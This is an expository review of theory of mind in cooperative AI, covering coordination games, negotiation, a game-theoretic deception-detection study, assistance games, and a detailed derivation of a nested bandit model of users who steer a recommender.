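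The adaptive agents were less impressive in Overcooked with a mixture of partners, including some that did not use a language model. They took 48 or 49 steps on average, about the same as an agent from an older method that trains a population of partners together. Matching also mattered less in a game with three letters, where two of the three choices fit with whatever the partner does. Some mismatched pairs averaged over 60 points, and one matched pair averaged only 46.5. Mu and colleagues also made the language model's output more random in that test, so the third letter may not account for the whole difference. All the partners in these tests were programs.

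### Evidence from human teams

People sometimes expect theory of mind to make machines better partners because of studies of human teams. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others. This general ability was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence. It was somewhat more strongly related to their average score on a test called Reading the Mind in the Eyes, with a correlation of 0.26.

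Test-takers look at photographs of people's eyes and pick the word that best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, found that the scores predicted performance equally well for teams whose members communicated only by text and never saw each other. The test therefore seems to measure something broader than skill at reading faces.

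But the test does not measure nested belief. Deciding that a stranger in a photograph looks worried means attributing one mental state to one person, so someone could score perfectly without considering what a teammate thinks she thinks. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation between groups, and it does not show that reading emotions made the better groups better. These studies give some reason to build machines that notice when a partner is confused or annoyed, but no reason to add a second or third order of belief.

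### Negotiation

A negotiator has to find a deal that suits the other side and also keep a good share of it. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) simulated this with a game called Colored Trails. Players cross a board of coloured tiles and use up a chip of the matching colour for each step. They score points for reaching a goal and for any chips left over. Two rival bidders each offer to swap chips with a third player, the responder, who accepts whichever offer is better for her, or neither.

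Thinking about the rival can make a bidder more generous. Suppose he predicts that the rival is equally likely to make an offer the responder would refuse or one that would gain her 55 points. If he proposes a swap that gains him 75 points and her 55, she will accept it with probability 0.75, so it is worth about 56 points to him on average. She is certain to accept a swap that gains him 70 and her 60, so that one is worth 70.

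The bidders choose between orders much as the agents in the competitive games do, but a nearly correct prediction counts as a partial success. A bidder uses each order to estimate how good the rival's offer was for the rival, compared with the best offer the rival could have made. If it was 80 per cent as good, the bidder's confidence in that order moves a tenth of the way towards 0.8.

When the board, chips and goals stayed the same for a thousand games, theory of mind helped bidders little. Against a zeroth-order rival, a first-order bidder gained 16.8 points on average, compared with 14.8 for a zeroth-order bidder, and deeper bidders did no better than the first-order one. Second and third order helped only when the rival also used theory of mind, and fourth order did not help. The responder benefited most. Her gain rose from 21.4 points with two zeroth-order bidders to 28.1 with two second-order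 bidders, while each bidder's gain fell slightly.

When the board, chips and goals changed every time, theory of mind became much more valuable. A zeroth-order bidder relies on how often the responder has accepted an offer in exactly the same situation. With about 300 quadrillion (5²⁵) possible boards, he almost never sees the same situation twice, and he gained nothing on average. A bidder with theory of mind can work out what the responder and the rival bidder want on a board he has never seen.

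This comparison disadvantages the zeroth-order bidder, who cannot apply anything learned on one board to a similar one. Unpredictability would probably do less harm to a learner that can, such as the simple bandit in the word game.

Depth can also help when negotiators don't know each other's goals. In *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2017), first-order theory of mind had limited value, but second-order theory of mind helped a great deal because it let agents consider how their offers would reveal what they wanted. People who negotiated with these agents used second-order reasoning of their own accord when the agent could too.

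### Deceiving a shallower agent, and defending one

If the two sides want different things, a deeper agent can use its model of a shallower one to mislead it. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this in a twelve-round game. In each round, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If she accepts, they split the money that way, and if she rejects, neither gets anything.

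The receiver knows of three kinds of sender, none of which models her. One makes random offers. The other two are greedy and try to keep as much as possible, but they raise their offers after a rejection, up to a limit. She infers from the offers which kind she faces. She rejects low offers from a greedy sender to push them up, but accepts everything from a random sender because a rejection would not change what he does next.

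A first-order sender can simulate the receiver's reasoning. He starts with a fairly high offer, which a greedy sender would be very unlikely to make, so she concludes that he is random. Then he cuts his offers sharply. She keeps accepting because a random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other run. The sender keeps 40 to 70 per cent more than she expects. More evidence does not help her, because none of her hypotheses includes a sender who models her.

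An extra order would protect her from this sender, but not from one who reasoned a step further still. Alon and colleagues instead propose the aleph-IPOMDP, which adds two checks to an ordinary interactive POMDP:

- **Are the offers typical?** The receiver simulates offers from each kind of sender she knows and compares them with the real ones. One way to do this is to compress both with gzip, a common file-compression program. A long run of identical low offers compresses much better than random offers do.
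- **Is her income typical?** She compares her total so far with the totals she would expect from each kind of sender.

If a kind of sender fails either check, she rules it out for the rest of the game. If no kinds are left, she knows that the sender is outside her model, though not what he is trying to do, and she rejects every offer from then on.

This costs her money too, but it works as a threat. The deeper sender can simulate the checks along with the rest of her reasoning, so he knows what will trigger them. In the simulations, he had to vary his offers more and give her more in total to pass as random, which narrowed the gap between their incomes. At most settings, a sender who wanted to keep at least half of the money preferred not to deal with her.

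Stricter checks also produce more false alarms. At the strictest settings, the receiver mistook random senders for deceivers and lost income by rejecting their offers. The problem would be worse with people. Alon and colleagues assume that any mismatch comes from the other agent's depth, but people also get tired, make mistakes and change their minds. A recommender that stopped cooperating for good after a few odd answers would be useless, so a real system would need a milder response, such as asking the person what she meant.

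### An evolutionary argument for limited depth

If deeper reasoning helps people outwit each other, evolution might have been expected to produce much more of it. The obvious reply is that it takes too much brainpower. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?*, argue that depth could have stayed limited even if it cost the brain nothing. Their argument combines a model of Bayesian learners of different depths with evolutionary game theory:

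1. Natural selection favours a depth according to how well it does against the others in the population. The best depth therefore depends on who else is around.
2. In competition, a deeper reasoner has an advantage over a shallower one but cannot exploit it fully. She has to infer how her opponent reasons from his choices, and if she considers more kinds of opponent, she needs more evidence to tell them apart. The authors call this an informational cost.
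3. In cooperation, shallower reasoners do better.
4. People both compete and cooperate, so selection can keep depth limited and allow shallow reasoners to survive alongside deeper ones.

A short series of choices reveals little about someone's level, which fits the second premise. The small gains from third-order reasoning in the Groningen simulations also support the premise, although those gains were small because the opponent kept changing its approach.

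The third premise is less secure. It holds in the Tacit Communication Game when Senders take the shortest route, but when their routes cross the target, a second-order Sender and a first-order Receiver never fail. Unpredictable surroundings may also favour deeper reasoning, and de Weerd and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved higher-order theory of mind to cope with them. So the argument shows how limited depth could have evolved even if deeper reasoning took no extra brainpower, but it doesn't establish whether it evolved that way.

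## Assistance games: a person who teaches and a machine that expects to be taught

In the Tacit Communication Game, only the Sender knew where the tokens should end up, and he could tell the Receiver only through his moves. In an assistance game, a person takes the Sender's role and a machine takes the Receiver's. The person's actions also do part of the task, so she may have to choose between making progress on it and making her goal clear.

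Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game by listing its parts:

- the states of the world, which both players can see
- the actions open to each player, and the probability of each next state given both actions
- a set Θ of possible goals, where only the person knows the true goal θ
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and the goal, and which both players receive
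- a starting distribution over states and goals, and a discount factor for later rewards

The person and the machine share a reward, so both do better if she teaches it the goal and it learns, although the rules include nothing about teaching or learning.

In one example, a person and a machine make office supplies. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the machine initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She makes two items while the machine watches. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

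Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so she would make two staples if she were working alone. A machine that expects her to act this way would infer that she prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the machine infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the machine's.

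By the same calculation, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. So even if a designer builds a machine to learn from people who act as if nobody were watching, its users have a reason to act differently.

A literal person acts only to achieve the goal, and a literal machine interprets her actions on that assumption. A pedagogic person also considers what the machine will learn from her actions, and a pragmatic machine takes this into account when it interprets them.

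### Strategies that fit each other

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that solving a single POMDP gives the best pair of strategies for the two players. This avoids endlessly nested beliefs, but only if both players are perfectly rational and can agree on their strategies before the game starts.

A new user and a machine have made no such agreement. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, therefore model a person who makes mistakes and a machine that allows for them. If b is the machine's belief about the goal, the two rules are

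P(a_H | θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | θ) · b(θ)

The first rule makes her more likely to choose actions with a high value Q, and the second is Bayesian updating. Q includes what the team can achieve later, which depends on the machine's new belief b′, and b′ depends on how she chooses. The solution is a pair of rules that are consistent with each other, and a program can find it by working backwards from the end of the game.

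In a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup, but the machine initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she does nothing. A pragmatic machine concludes she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach. A literal machine sees the same actions and fails to make the soup.

With four possible recipes and β = 5, pragmatic machines paired with pedagogic people made the right dish 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for literal pairs. At β = 1, where people make many more mistakes, the figures were 29 and 24 per cent.

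Both players changed at once, so we can't tell from these figures which of them produced the improvement. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also simulated mismatched pairs in a similar cooking game, and most of the benefit there came from the person. When a perfectly rational person taught, the team always made the right recipe, even if the machine expected a perfectly rational literal person. When she did not teach, success fell to 74 per cent with a pragmatic machine and 70 per cent with a literal one.

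There may also be several pairs of strategies that fit each other. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a red and a blue button who wants the machine to fetch a red or a blue object. The person can press either button to ask for the red object and the other to ask for the blue one, as long as the machine uses the same code. People usually settle on the code in which the colors match, but the equations alone do not determine that choice.

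### Three steps up from a literal person

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's ladder avoids this problem by starting with a literal person and adding one response at a time. In the formulas below, b(θ) is the machine's belief about the goal θ before the person acts, and Q*(a, r; θ) is the value of the person's action a and the machine's action r if the machine knows the goal from then on.

1. H0 works alone. She chooses action a with probability P₀(a | θ) ∝ exp(β_H · Q₀(a; θ)), where Q₀ is its value to someone with no helper.
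2. R1 infers the goal from H0's rule, so its new belief is b₁(θ | a) ∝ P₀(a | θ) · b(θ). It chooses r with a probability proportional to exp(β_R · V(r)), where V(r) is the average of Q* under that belief.
3. H2 anticipates R1. Her value Q₂(a; θ) is the average of Q*(a, r; θ) over R1's likely responses, and she chooses a with probability P₂(a | θ) ∝ exp(β_H · Q₂(a; θ)).
4. R3 infers the goal from H2's rule, so b₃(θ | a) ∝ P₂(a | θ) · b(θ). It then takes the action with the highest average value.

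Lazarski and Fernández Fisac illustrate the ladder with toy blocks. A person and a machine have already put one block on top of another, and each will add one more, with the person going first. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the machine gives it a probability of only 0.2. She puts her block at the side. H0 would always do this for the wide shape, and would do it half the time for the tall one, because there either block can go first. If b is the prior probability of the wide shape, R1's belief in it becomes

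b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This gives a belief of 0.33. The formula already assumes a perfectly rational person, so assuming more rationality can't raise it. A perfectly rational person who wants the tall shape could also start at the side.

R1 still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top. If she had started on top instead, R1 would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape and would have put its block at the side, so she gets the tall shape either way. The same happens whenever the prior for the wide shape is below one third, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a machine incorrigible.

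H2 takes R1's responses into account. With β_R = 1, her expected rewards are as follows.

| Person's goal | Starts at the side | Starts on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start on top, because R1 is more likely to respond correctly, so starting at the side suggests the wide shape. After that move, R3 assigns the wide shape a probability of 0.71 if β_H is 5 and 0.95 if β_H is 10, and this probability approaches 1 as β_H grows. At β_H = 1 it is only 0.31, so a pragmatic machine also fails if it models her choices as very erratic.

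The result depends on R1 occasionally choosing an action that it rates as worse. If R1 never made mistakes, both of H2's opening moves would certainly lead to the tall shape, and she would have no reason to prefer either. As R1 becomes more reliable, the difference between the moves shrinks exponentially. With β_R = 10, β_H has to be about 1,700 for R3's belief to reach 0.95. Few people would act on such a small difference, but R1 exists only inside R3's model, so a designer can choose a noisier R1 for the calculation.

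### When R3 is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that stopping at R3 is optimal under two conditions, in the limit where both players are perfectly rational:

- The signals are disjoint. H2's best actions for one goal are never among her best actions for another.
- The signals are free. After any of these actions, the team can still do as well as it could have done if the machine had known the goal all along.

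Disjoint signals make R3 certain of the goal after one action, and that action loses the team nothing because the signals are free. The team therefore scores as much as a fully informed team, which no strategy can beat, so adding H4 and R5 could not help.

Both conditions hold in the block example. With a third goal and still only two moves, they could not both hold, because at least two goals would share a move and R3 might remain unsure. The paperclip example also violates the second condition. At θ = 0.49, a fully informed team would score 51.02, with the person making two staples and the machine making 50 of each item. The pedagogic person's signal lowers the score to 51. Another round of reasoning does not change anyone's choice in that game, but the theorem does not guarantee this in general.

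A program can check both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions for each player, which is far less than planning in a POMDP usually takes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method without human participants, by calculating beliefs in the block example for many priors and levels of rationality.

### Which mistake is worse?

All of this assumes that the person really is pedagogic. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a designer gets this wrong, and proved that one of the two possible mistakes is never better than the other. Let U(H, R) be the average reward of a person H with a machine R. In the ladder's labels, the proof has three steps:

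1. U(H2, R3) ≥ U(H2, R1), because R3 is the best response to H2.
2. U(H2, R1) ≥ U(H0, R1), because H2 adapts to R1 and does at least as well with it as H0 does.
3. U(H0, R1) ≥ U(H0, R3), because R1 is the best response to H0.

So a pragmatic machine with a literal person never does better than a literal machine with a pedagogic person. The proof covers every game in which the players share a reward, and the person need not be fully rational as long as her teaching does not make things worse. (A similar mismatch turns up in simulations of the bandit.)

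We can calculate all four pairings for the block example. With perfectly rational players and a prior of 0.2 for the wide shape, the average rewards are:

| | Literal machine (R1) | Pragmatic machine (R3) |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person (H0) | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic person (H2) | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic machine, R3, does badly with literal people who want the tall shape. Half of them start at the side without meaning anything by it, and R3 takes this as a request for the wide shape.

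The literal machine ranks higher for a designer who wants to protect against the worst case, but which machine does better on average depends on how many people teach. In this example, the pragmatic machine does better if more than half of them do. If the prior for the wide shape is 0.05, that threshold rises to about 90 per cent, because very few people want the shape that R1 gets wrong. When the prior is above one third, the two machines make the same moves.

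### How people teach

The best evidence on whether people teach comes from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Sixty people moved across a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a points penalty, and the participants knew which. Half of them earned points only for their own moves. The other half also earned whatever a second person scored on a new grid after watching them.

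People who were teaching took detours over several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were not teaching. A standard literal algorithm learned the values of the tiles better from the teachers' routes, even though it is built on the assumption that nobody is teaching.

Milli and Dragan then used these routes to compare a literal and a pragmatic machine. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic machine did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal machine did with people who were. It also did slightly worse than the literal machine with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic machine had done better in simulations with ideal teachers, but that advantage disappeared with real ones.

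One possible reason is that some people in the teaching group did not really teach. The pedagogic model described only 70 per cent of the group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pragmatic machine's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal machine's hardly changed. But the pragmatic machine was still more accurate, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

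Giving the machine a model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour did not help, although it predicted people's routes much better. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen using an example with two goals, A and B, and three possible demonstrations. Only A leads to the first demonstration and only B leads to the third, but either can lead to the second. A model could badly underestimate how often B leads to the third and still infer the goal correctly, since that demonstration identifies B anyway. The machine mainly needs the right odds of A versus B after the second demonstration, and a model that predicts better overall can get those odds wrong.

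In their numbers, the better predictor does worse partly because the machine starts with even odds, although B is the goal in six cases out of nine. With the right starting odds, the better predictor would also have been better at inferring the goal. Wrong starting odds cannot explain the grid experiment, where each participant saw every combination of safe and costly colours once, so the problem there must be in the model of how people teach.

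### Control over the machine

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic machine responds more to what a person does, whether or not its model of her is accurate, and so gives her more control over the outcome. The block example supports the claim about control, since with R1 and a prior of 0.2 nothing the person does will produce the wide shape, whereas with R3 she can get either shape by choosing her first move. Milli and Dragan's ranking leaves out that control because it measures what people get from the strategies they already use.

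But control is only useful to someone who knows how the machine will interpret her actions. A literal person who wants the tall shape and starts at the side has as much control as anyone else, but she gets the wrong shape. After a few failures she might learn to start on top, which takes no extra effort. Learning would take longer in a game where signaling takes more effort or the code is less obvious, and a machine that responds strongly to her actions also responds strongly to her mistakes. The reply therefore answers the objection for people who understand the machine or have time to learn, but not for someone using it for the first time.

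Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot in which they told twelve participants that one virtual robot was a "student" that expected them to teach it and that the other would only observe. The "student" was clearly more successful when there were five possible recipes, but not with two, three or four. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the "student". Several said they had behaved much the same with both robots, which suggests that some people teach without prompting. But the labels may have influenced their preferences, and ten of the twelve had a technical background.

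A designer can also fit a model to recordings of people instead of assuming either kind of person. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, did this in the building game Minecraft, where the assistant has to work out which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures a player wants. They recorded five people building houses, half the time with an experienced player helping, and trained an assistant to work with a model of those players. A pure imitation model predicted the players best. Models that combined imitation with planning predicted them slightly less well but produced better assistants, which fits Milli and Dragan's warning about choosing a model by how well it predicts people.

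In simulation, the assistant cut the number of building actions the player needed from 245 to 179. It also saved work for real players. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating the helper. Players noticed that when they broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the assistant would remove others like them.

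This is good evidence that an assistance game can work without a theory of how people teach. But the model needed recordings of people with a helper, and what it learned from them doesn't change after training. If players learn how the assistant interprets their moves and start to steer it, they will gradually stop resembling the people in the recordings.

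## The bandit case: how the nested model works

A recommender that meets someone for the first time has no recordings of her to learn from, and it may get only fifteen answers before she leaves. In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, Peltola and colleagues deal with this by writing down in advance how a person would steer a simple bandit, so that the system only has to learn what she wants. Their model has three layers:

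- an inner bandit, which treats every answer as a rating
- a person who knows how the inner bandit works and chooses her answers to steer it
- an outer bandit, the system she is really using, which infers her preferences on the assumption that she is steering the inner one

The inner bandit never asks anybody anything. The outer bandit simulates it to work out what the person expects her answers to do.

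### The inner bandit

Each of the K words in the game is an arm with a feature vector x of M numbers. The person's preferences are a vector θ, with one weight for each feature. The relevance of word k to her target is

μ_k = σ(x_kᵀθ)

Here x_kᵀθ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns that sum into a probability. Sums of −4, 0 and 2 give relevances of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.88.

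In the passive user model, the person says yes to word i with a probability equal to its relevance:

p_passive(yes | θ) = σ(x_iᵀθ)

The inner bandit starts with a normal distribution around zero for each weight and revises its belief by Bayes' rule after each answer.

The bandit chooses its next question by Thompson sampling, so the probability that it asks about word k is the probability, under its current belief, that k is the most relevant word:

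Pr(next = k) = ∫ 1{word k is the most relevant under θ} · p(θ | answers so far) dθ

The bandit can pick a question with a single draw, so it doesn't need to compute this integral. Someone who wants to steer the bandit does, because she has to know how each answer would change the probability of every possible next question.

### The person who steers it

The person's problem is a Markov decision process, which is like a POMDP except that the agent can see the true state. It has these parts:

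- The state is the history h, meaning all the questions and answers so far, up to the question she now has to answer.
- The actions are yes and no.
- The transition rule is the inner bandit, which updates its belief on her answer and draws the next question.
- The reward is the value to her of the word in the question, xᵀθ.
- The horizon T is the number of questions she looks ahead, and a discount factor γ can give the later ones less weight.

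Only the draw of the next question is random. The inner bandit's belief is a fixed calculation from the history, so she can work out what that belief would be after a yes or a no. The belief in this problem is the bandit's belief about her, and she is certain of the target and of how the bandit will react.

The reward leaves out σ, which one reviewer found unclear in the NeurIPS reviews of *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (2019). Leaving it out makes the value of a word a plain weighted sum, which makes the outer bandit's inference much simpler. Oddly, it also makes a rise in relevance from 0.95 to 0.99 worth as much to the modelled person as a rise from 0.5 to 0.84.

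Peltola and colleagues call the person a teacher, after machine teaching, the study of how to find the smallest set of examples that will lead a learning program to the right model. Teachers in that field usually pick the examples and have to label them truthfully. Here the bandit picks the questions, so the person controls only her answers, which can be false.

The row of ten items, where the best answer about a poor item is yes, shows why she might. The items are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and each has three features. The first is always 1, the second is highest at 0.2 and fades with distance, and the third does the same around 0.8. The person's weights on these features are −4, 4.5 and 6.5, in that order, so relevance is a little over 0.6 near 0.2, about 0.9 near 0.8, and close to zero far from both.

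The first question is about the sixth item, which is at position 0.56 and has a relevance of only 0.06. It is closer to the higher peak at 0.8 than to the lower one at 0.2, so it scores higher on the higher peak's feature. The inner bandit starts out equally uncertain about all the weights, and a yes raises each weight in proportion to the item's score on the corresponding feature. The constant feature affects all ten items equally, so it doesn't change their order. Of the other two weights, the one for the higher peak rises more, which makes the next question more likely to be about an item near that peak. A no has the opposite effect, so yes is the better answer for someone who looks one question ahead.

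As a result, the inner bandit's estimate for the sixth item is too high. This does little harm if only a few questions remain, and Peltola and colleagues argue only that truthful answers can be worse over a limited number of questions. One NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper does not explain why or under what conditions false answers help. Another partly explained this by noting that the arms have to share features, because a false answer about one arm helps only if it changes the estimates for others.

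### How the outer bandit interprets an answer

The outer bandit assumes that the person chooses the better answer most of the time but sometimes slips. The probability of answer y is

p_active(y | h, θ) = exp(β · Q(h, y; θ)) / [exp(β · Q(h, yes; θ)) + exp(β · Q(h, no; θ))]

Q(h, y; θ) is the total reward she can expect after answering y if all her later answers are optimal. The modelled person can therefore make a mistake now, but she plans as if she will make none later. As before, β is the rationality parameter.

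This formula replaces the passive likelihood in the outer bandit's Bayesian update. After t answers, its belief is

p(θ | answers) ∝ p(θ) · p_active(y₁ | h₁, θ) · … · p_active(y_t | h_t, θ)

This is inverse reinforcement learning, because the unknown θ is the person's reward and the answers are her actions. How she plans is also unknown, so the outer bandit assumes a particular way of planning.

If she looks only one question ahead, the formula becomes much simpler. Let p_(h,y) be the list of the inner bandit's K next-question probabilities after answer y, and let X be the table of all the words' features, with one row per word. Then

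p_active(y | h, θ) ∝ exp(β · θᵀXᵀp_(h,y))

The current word's relevance does not appear because the bandit has already asked about that word, and the person's answer cannot change that. Her answer depends only on what comes next.

Xᵀp_(h,y) is the average feature vector of the next question after answer y. If we write it as x̄_yes or x̄_no, the one-step likelihood is

p_active(yes | h, θ) = σ(β · (x̄_yes − x̄_no)ᵀθ)

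This likelihood has the same form as the passive one, σ(x_iᵀθ), with a different vector in place of x_i. A passive bandit treats a yes to "wood" as evidence that she likes words similar to "wood", while the outer bandit treats it as evidence that she prefers the questions that would follow a yes to those that would follow a no.

The difference x̄_yes − x̄_no also determines how much the outer bandit can learn from an answer. Late in a session, the inner bandit may have settled on one word and would ask nearly the same question after either answer. The difference is then close to zero, the modelled person answers more or less at random, and the outer bandit learns almost nothing from her. A feature with the same value for every word also cancels out of the difference. Steering answers can therefore show which words she finds more relevant, but not how relevant words are to her in general.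 Thompson sampling needs only the ranking.

For each question, the system goes through these steps:

1. Choose a question by Thompson sampling from the outer bandit's belief.
2. Record the person's answer.
3. Give a simulated inner bandit the real history plus a yes, and calculate the probabilities of its next question. Do the same with a no.
4. Use the two sets of probabilities to calculate how likely her actual answer was under each θ.
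5. Update the outer bandit's belief.

The system thus keeps two beliefs about the person, the one it acts on and the one it expects her to attribute to it. After she answers yes to "wood", the inner bandit's estimates rise for planks and timber, while the outer bandit may now favour "violin". The modelled person expects the system to choose its next question using the inner bandit's belief, but it uses the outer bandit's.

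The order of the answers also matters to the outer bandit, because each answer's meaning depends on what the person could expect the bandit to do at that point in the session. A passive bandit that receives a yes to "wood" and a no to "metal" ends up with the same belief whichever came first. Katt and Kaski, in *Theory of Mind in Human-in-the-Loop*, observe that order also matters in a more general model, where the answers are no longer independent data.

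### Two independent arms

An active model can extract much more from an answer, even when the arms have no features in common. Suppose arm 1 has the feature vector (1, 0) and arm 2 has (0, 1), so each arm's value is its own weight. The person's weights are either 0.25 for arm 1 and −0.25 for arm 2, or the reverse, and the outer bandit assigns equal probability to both. It asks about arm 1, and she says yes. Suppose also that the inner bandit asks about arm 1 again with probability 0.7 after a yes and 0.3 after a no.

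If arm 1 is better, the next question after a yes is worth 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.1 to her on average. After a no it is worth 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.7 × 0.25 = −0.1. With β = 20, the probability that she says yes is

e^(20 × 0.1) / [e^(20 × 0.1) + e^(20 × −0.1)] = e² / (e² + e⁻²) ≈ 0.982

If arm 2 is better, the two values swap and the probability of a yes is 0.018. The passive model uses only the weight of arm 1, which gives σ(0.25) = 0.562 if arm 1 is better and σ(−0.25) = 0.438 if it is worse.

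| User model | Chance of yes if arm 1 is better | Chance of yes if arm 2 is better | What one yes is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0.562 | 0.438 | 1.3 to 1 for arm 1 |
| Active, β = 5 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 2.7 to 1 for arm 1 |
| Active, β = 20 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 55 to 1 for arm 1 |

Under the passive model, reaching 55 to 1 would take sixteen yes answers in a row. But a person who favours arm 1 would still say no 44 per cent of the time, so getting there would take about 130 answers on average.

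Peltola and colleagues make a similar point without numbers, using two independent arms. As β grows, one answer about either arm is enough to show which is better. A steering person treats the question about arm 1 as a choice between the arms, so her answer also gives information about arm 2. Her best answers are yes to the better arm and no to the worse one, so she doesn't answer falsely in this case, but she is far more consistent than someone rating the arms.

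Much of the difference comes from the value of β, and setting it to 20 assumes that the person responds to very small gains. Peltola and colleagues use this value in simulations where the words' feature vectors have length 1 and the person's preference vector has length 8 and points at the target word. If a yes would make the next question more similar to the target by only 0.03 on average, on a scale where identical words score 1, the modelled person says yes more than 99 per cent of the time. A real person would have trouble noticing a difference that small.

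An overconfident model can also be badly wrong. Suppose the person in the two-arm case is only rating. When arm 1 is better, she still says no to it 44 per cent of the time. After a no, the outer bandit with β = 20 puts the odds that arm 2 is better at 55 to 1.

### Mixing the passive and active models

Peltola and colleagues therefore also give the outer bandit a mixture of the two likelihoods:

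p_mix(y | h, θ, α) = (1 − α) · p_passive(y | θ) + α · p_active(y | h, θ)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The system starts by considering every value equally likely and learns α along with the preferences.

In the two-arm case, the average value of α is 0.5 before the first answer. The chance of a yes is then 0.772 if arm 1 is better and 0.228 if arm 2 is, so one yes favours arm 1 by 3.4 to 1. These odds are much lower than 55 to 1, but still more than twice those under the passive model.

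The first answer gives no information about α. Either arm may be the better one, so the chance of a yes is one half whether she steers or rates. The machine begins to learn which she is doing only when it can compare answers. Suppose it asks about arm 1 twice, and the second answer affects the next question as much as the first did. Two matching answers are about 1.9 times as likely from someone who always steers as from someone who always rates. A yes and a no are about 14 times as likely from someone who always rates, because someone who steers with β = 20 would hardly ever contradict herself.

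In this formula, α is the share of her answers that are steering, not the probability that she is the kind of person who steers. In the model, she can steer on one question and rate on the next, as she might if she only sometimes sees where an answer would lead. A designer who believed that people either steer or rate throughout could instead apply a single weight to the two explanations of the whole session.

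The mixture limits the damage from a wrong assumption only for people who behave in one of these two ways. Someone who steers the system based on a different understanding of how it works matches neither part. Her answers may fit the active model poorly, and the outer bandit would then increasingly treat them as ratings, even though they are not.

### What keeps the computation small

A general interactive POMDP becomes too slow after a few levels. With one-step planning, this model needs only two simulated updates of the inner bandit per question, or thirty in a fifteen-question session. It needs so few because it is restricted in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption about the person or the task.

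| Restriction | What it saves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of arms and yes or no answers | Only two answers to compare at each question | The target is on the list, and yes or no is enough to steer with |
| Preferences are the only unknown | No need to track what she believes or has noticed | She knows what she wants, doesn't change her mind, and remembers every question and answer |
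| One fixed inner bandit | No search over possible pictures of the system | She predicts the inner bandit correctly |
| Nesting stops at second order | No further layers | She does not allow for the outer bandit's interpretation of her answers |
| Planning one to four questions ahead | A small tree of possible futures | She does not look further |
| Laplace approximation | A mean and a covariance matrix stand in for the whole belief | The belief has one fairly symmetrical peak |
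| Virtual arms | 2^(T−1) futures for each first answer, where an exact calculation needs K^T | An average of several words can stand in for the words themselves |

The second restriction may save the most. Both sides see the questions and answers in the word game, unlike the growls in the two-player tiger game, and there is no other evidence. She has no hidden beliefs in the model, so the system does not need to infer any.

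With one-step planning, the next-question probabilities also do not depend on θ, so the system can calculate x̄_yes − x̄_no once for each question and reuse it to test every possible set of preferences.

**The Laplace approximation** replaces the exact belief about θ with a normal distribution centred on the most probable θ. Its spread depends on how sharply the probability falls on either side of that value. Suppose the inner bandit in the two-arm case starts with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight. After a yes to arm 1, the most probable weight for that arm is 0.40 and its variance falls from 1 to 0.81, while the distribution for arm 2 stays the same. The chance that arm 1 has the higher weight is then 0.62, compared with 0.38 after a no. These figures are closer together than the 0.7 and 0.3 in the example, so a yes influences the bandit less and gives less information. At β = 20,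 a yes favours arm 1 by about 10 to 1.

With more arms, no simple formula gives these chances, so the program estimates them by sampling. To find the chance that a word is the best, it repeatedly draws values for all the other words and calculates the exact chance that this word beats the highest of them. It then averages the results, which gives a steadier estimate than drawing a value for every word and counting how often this one is highest.

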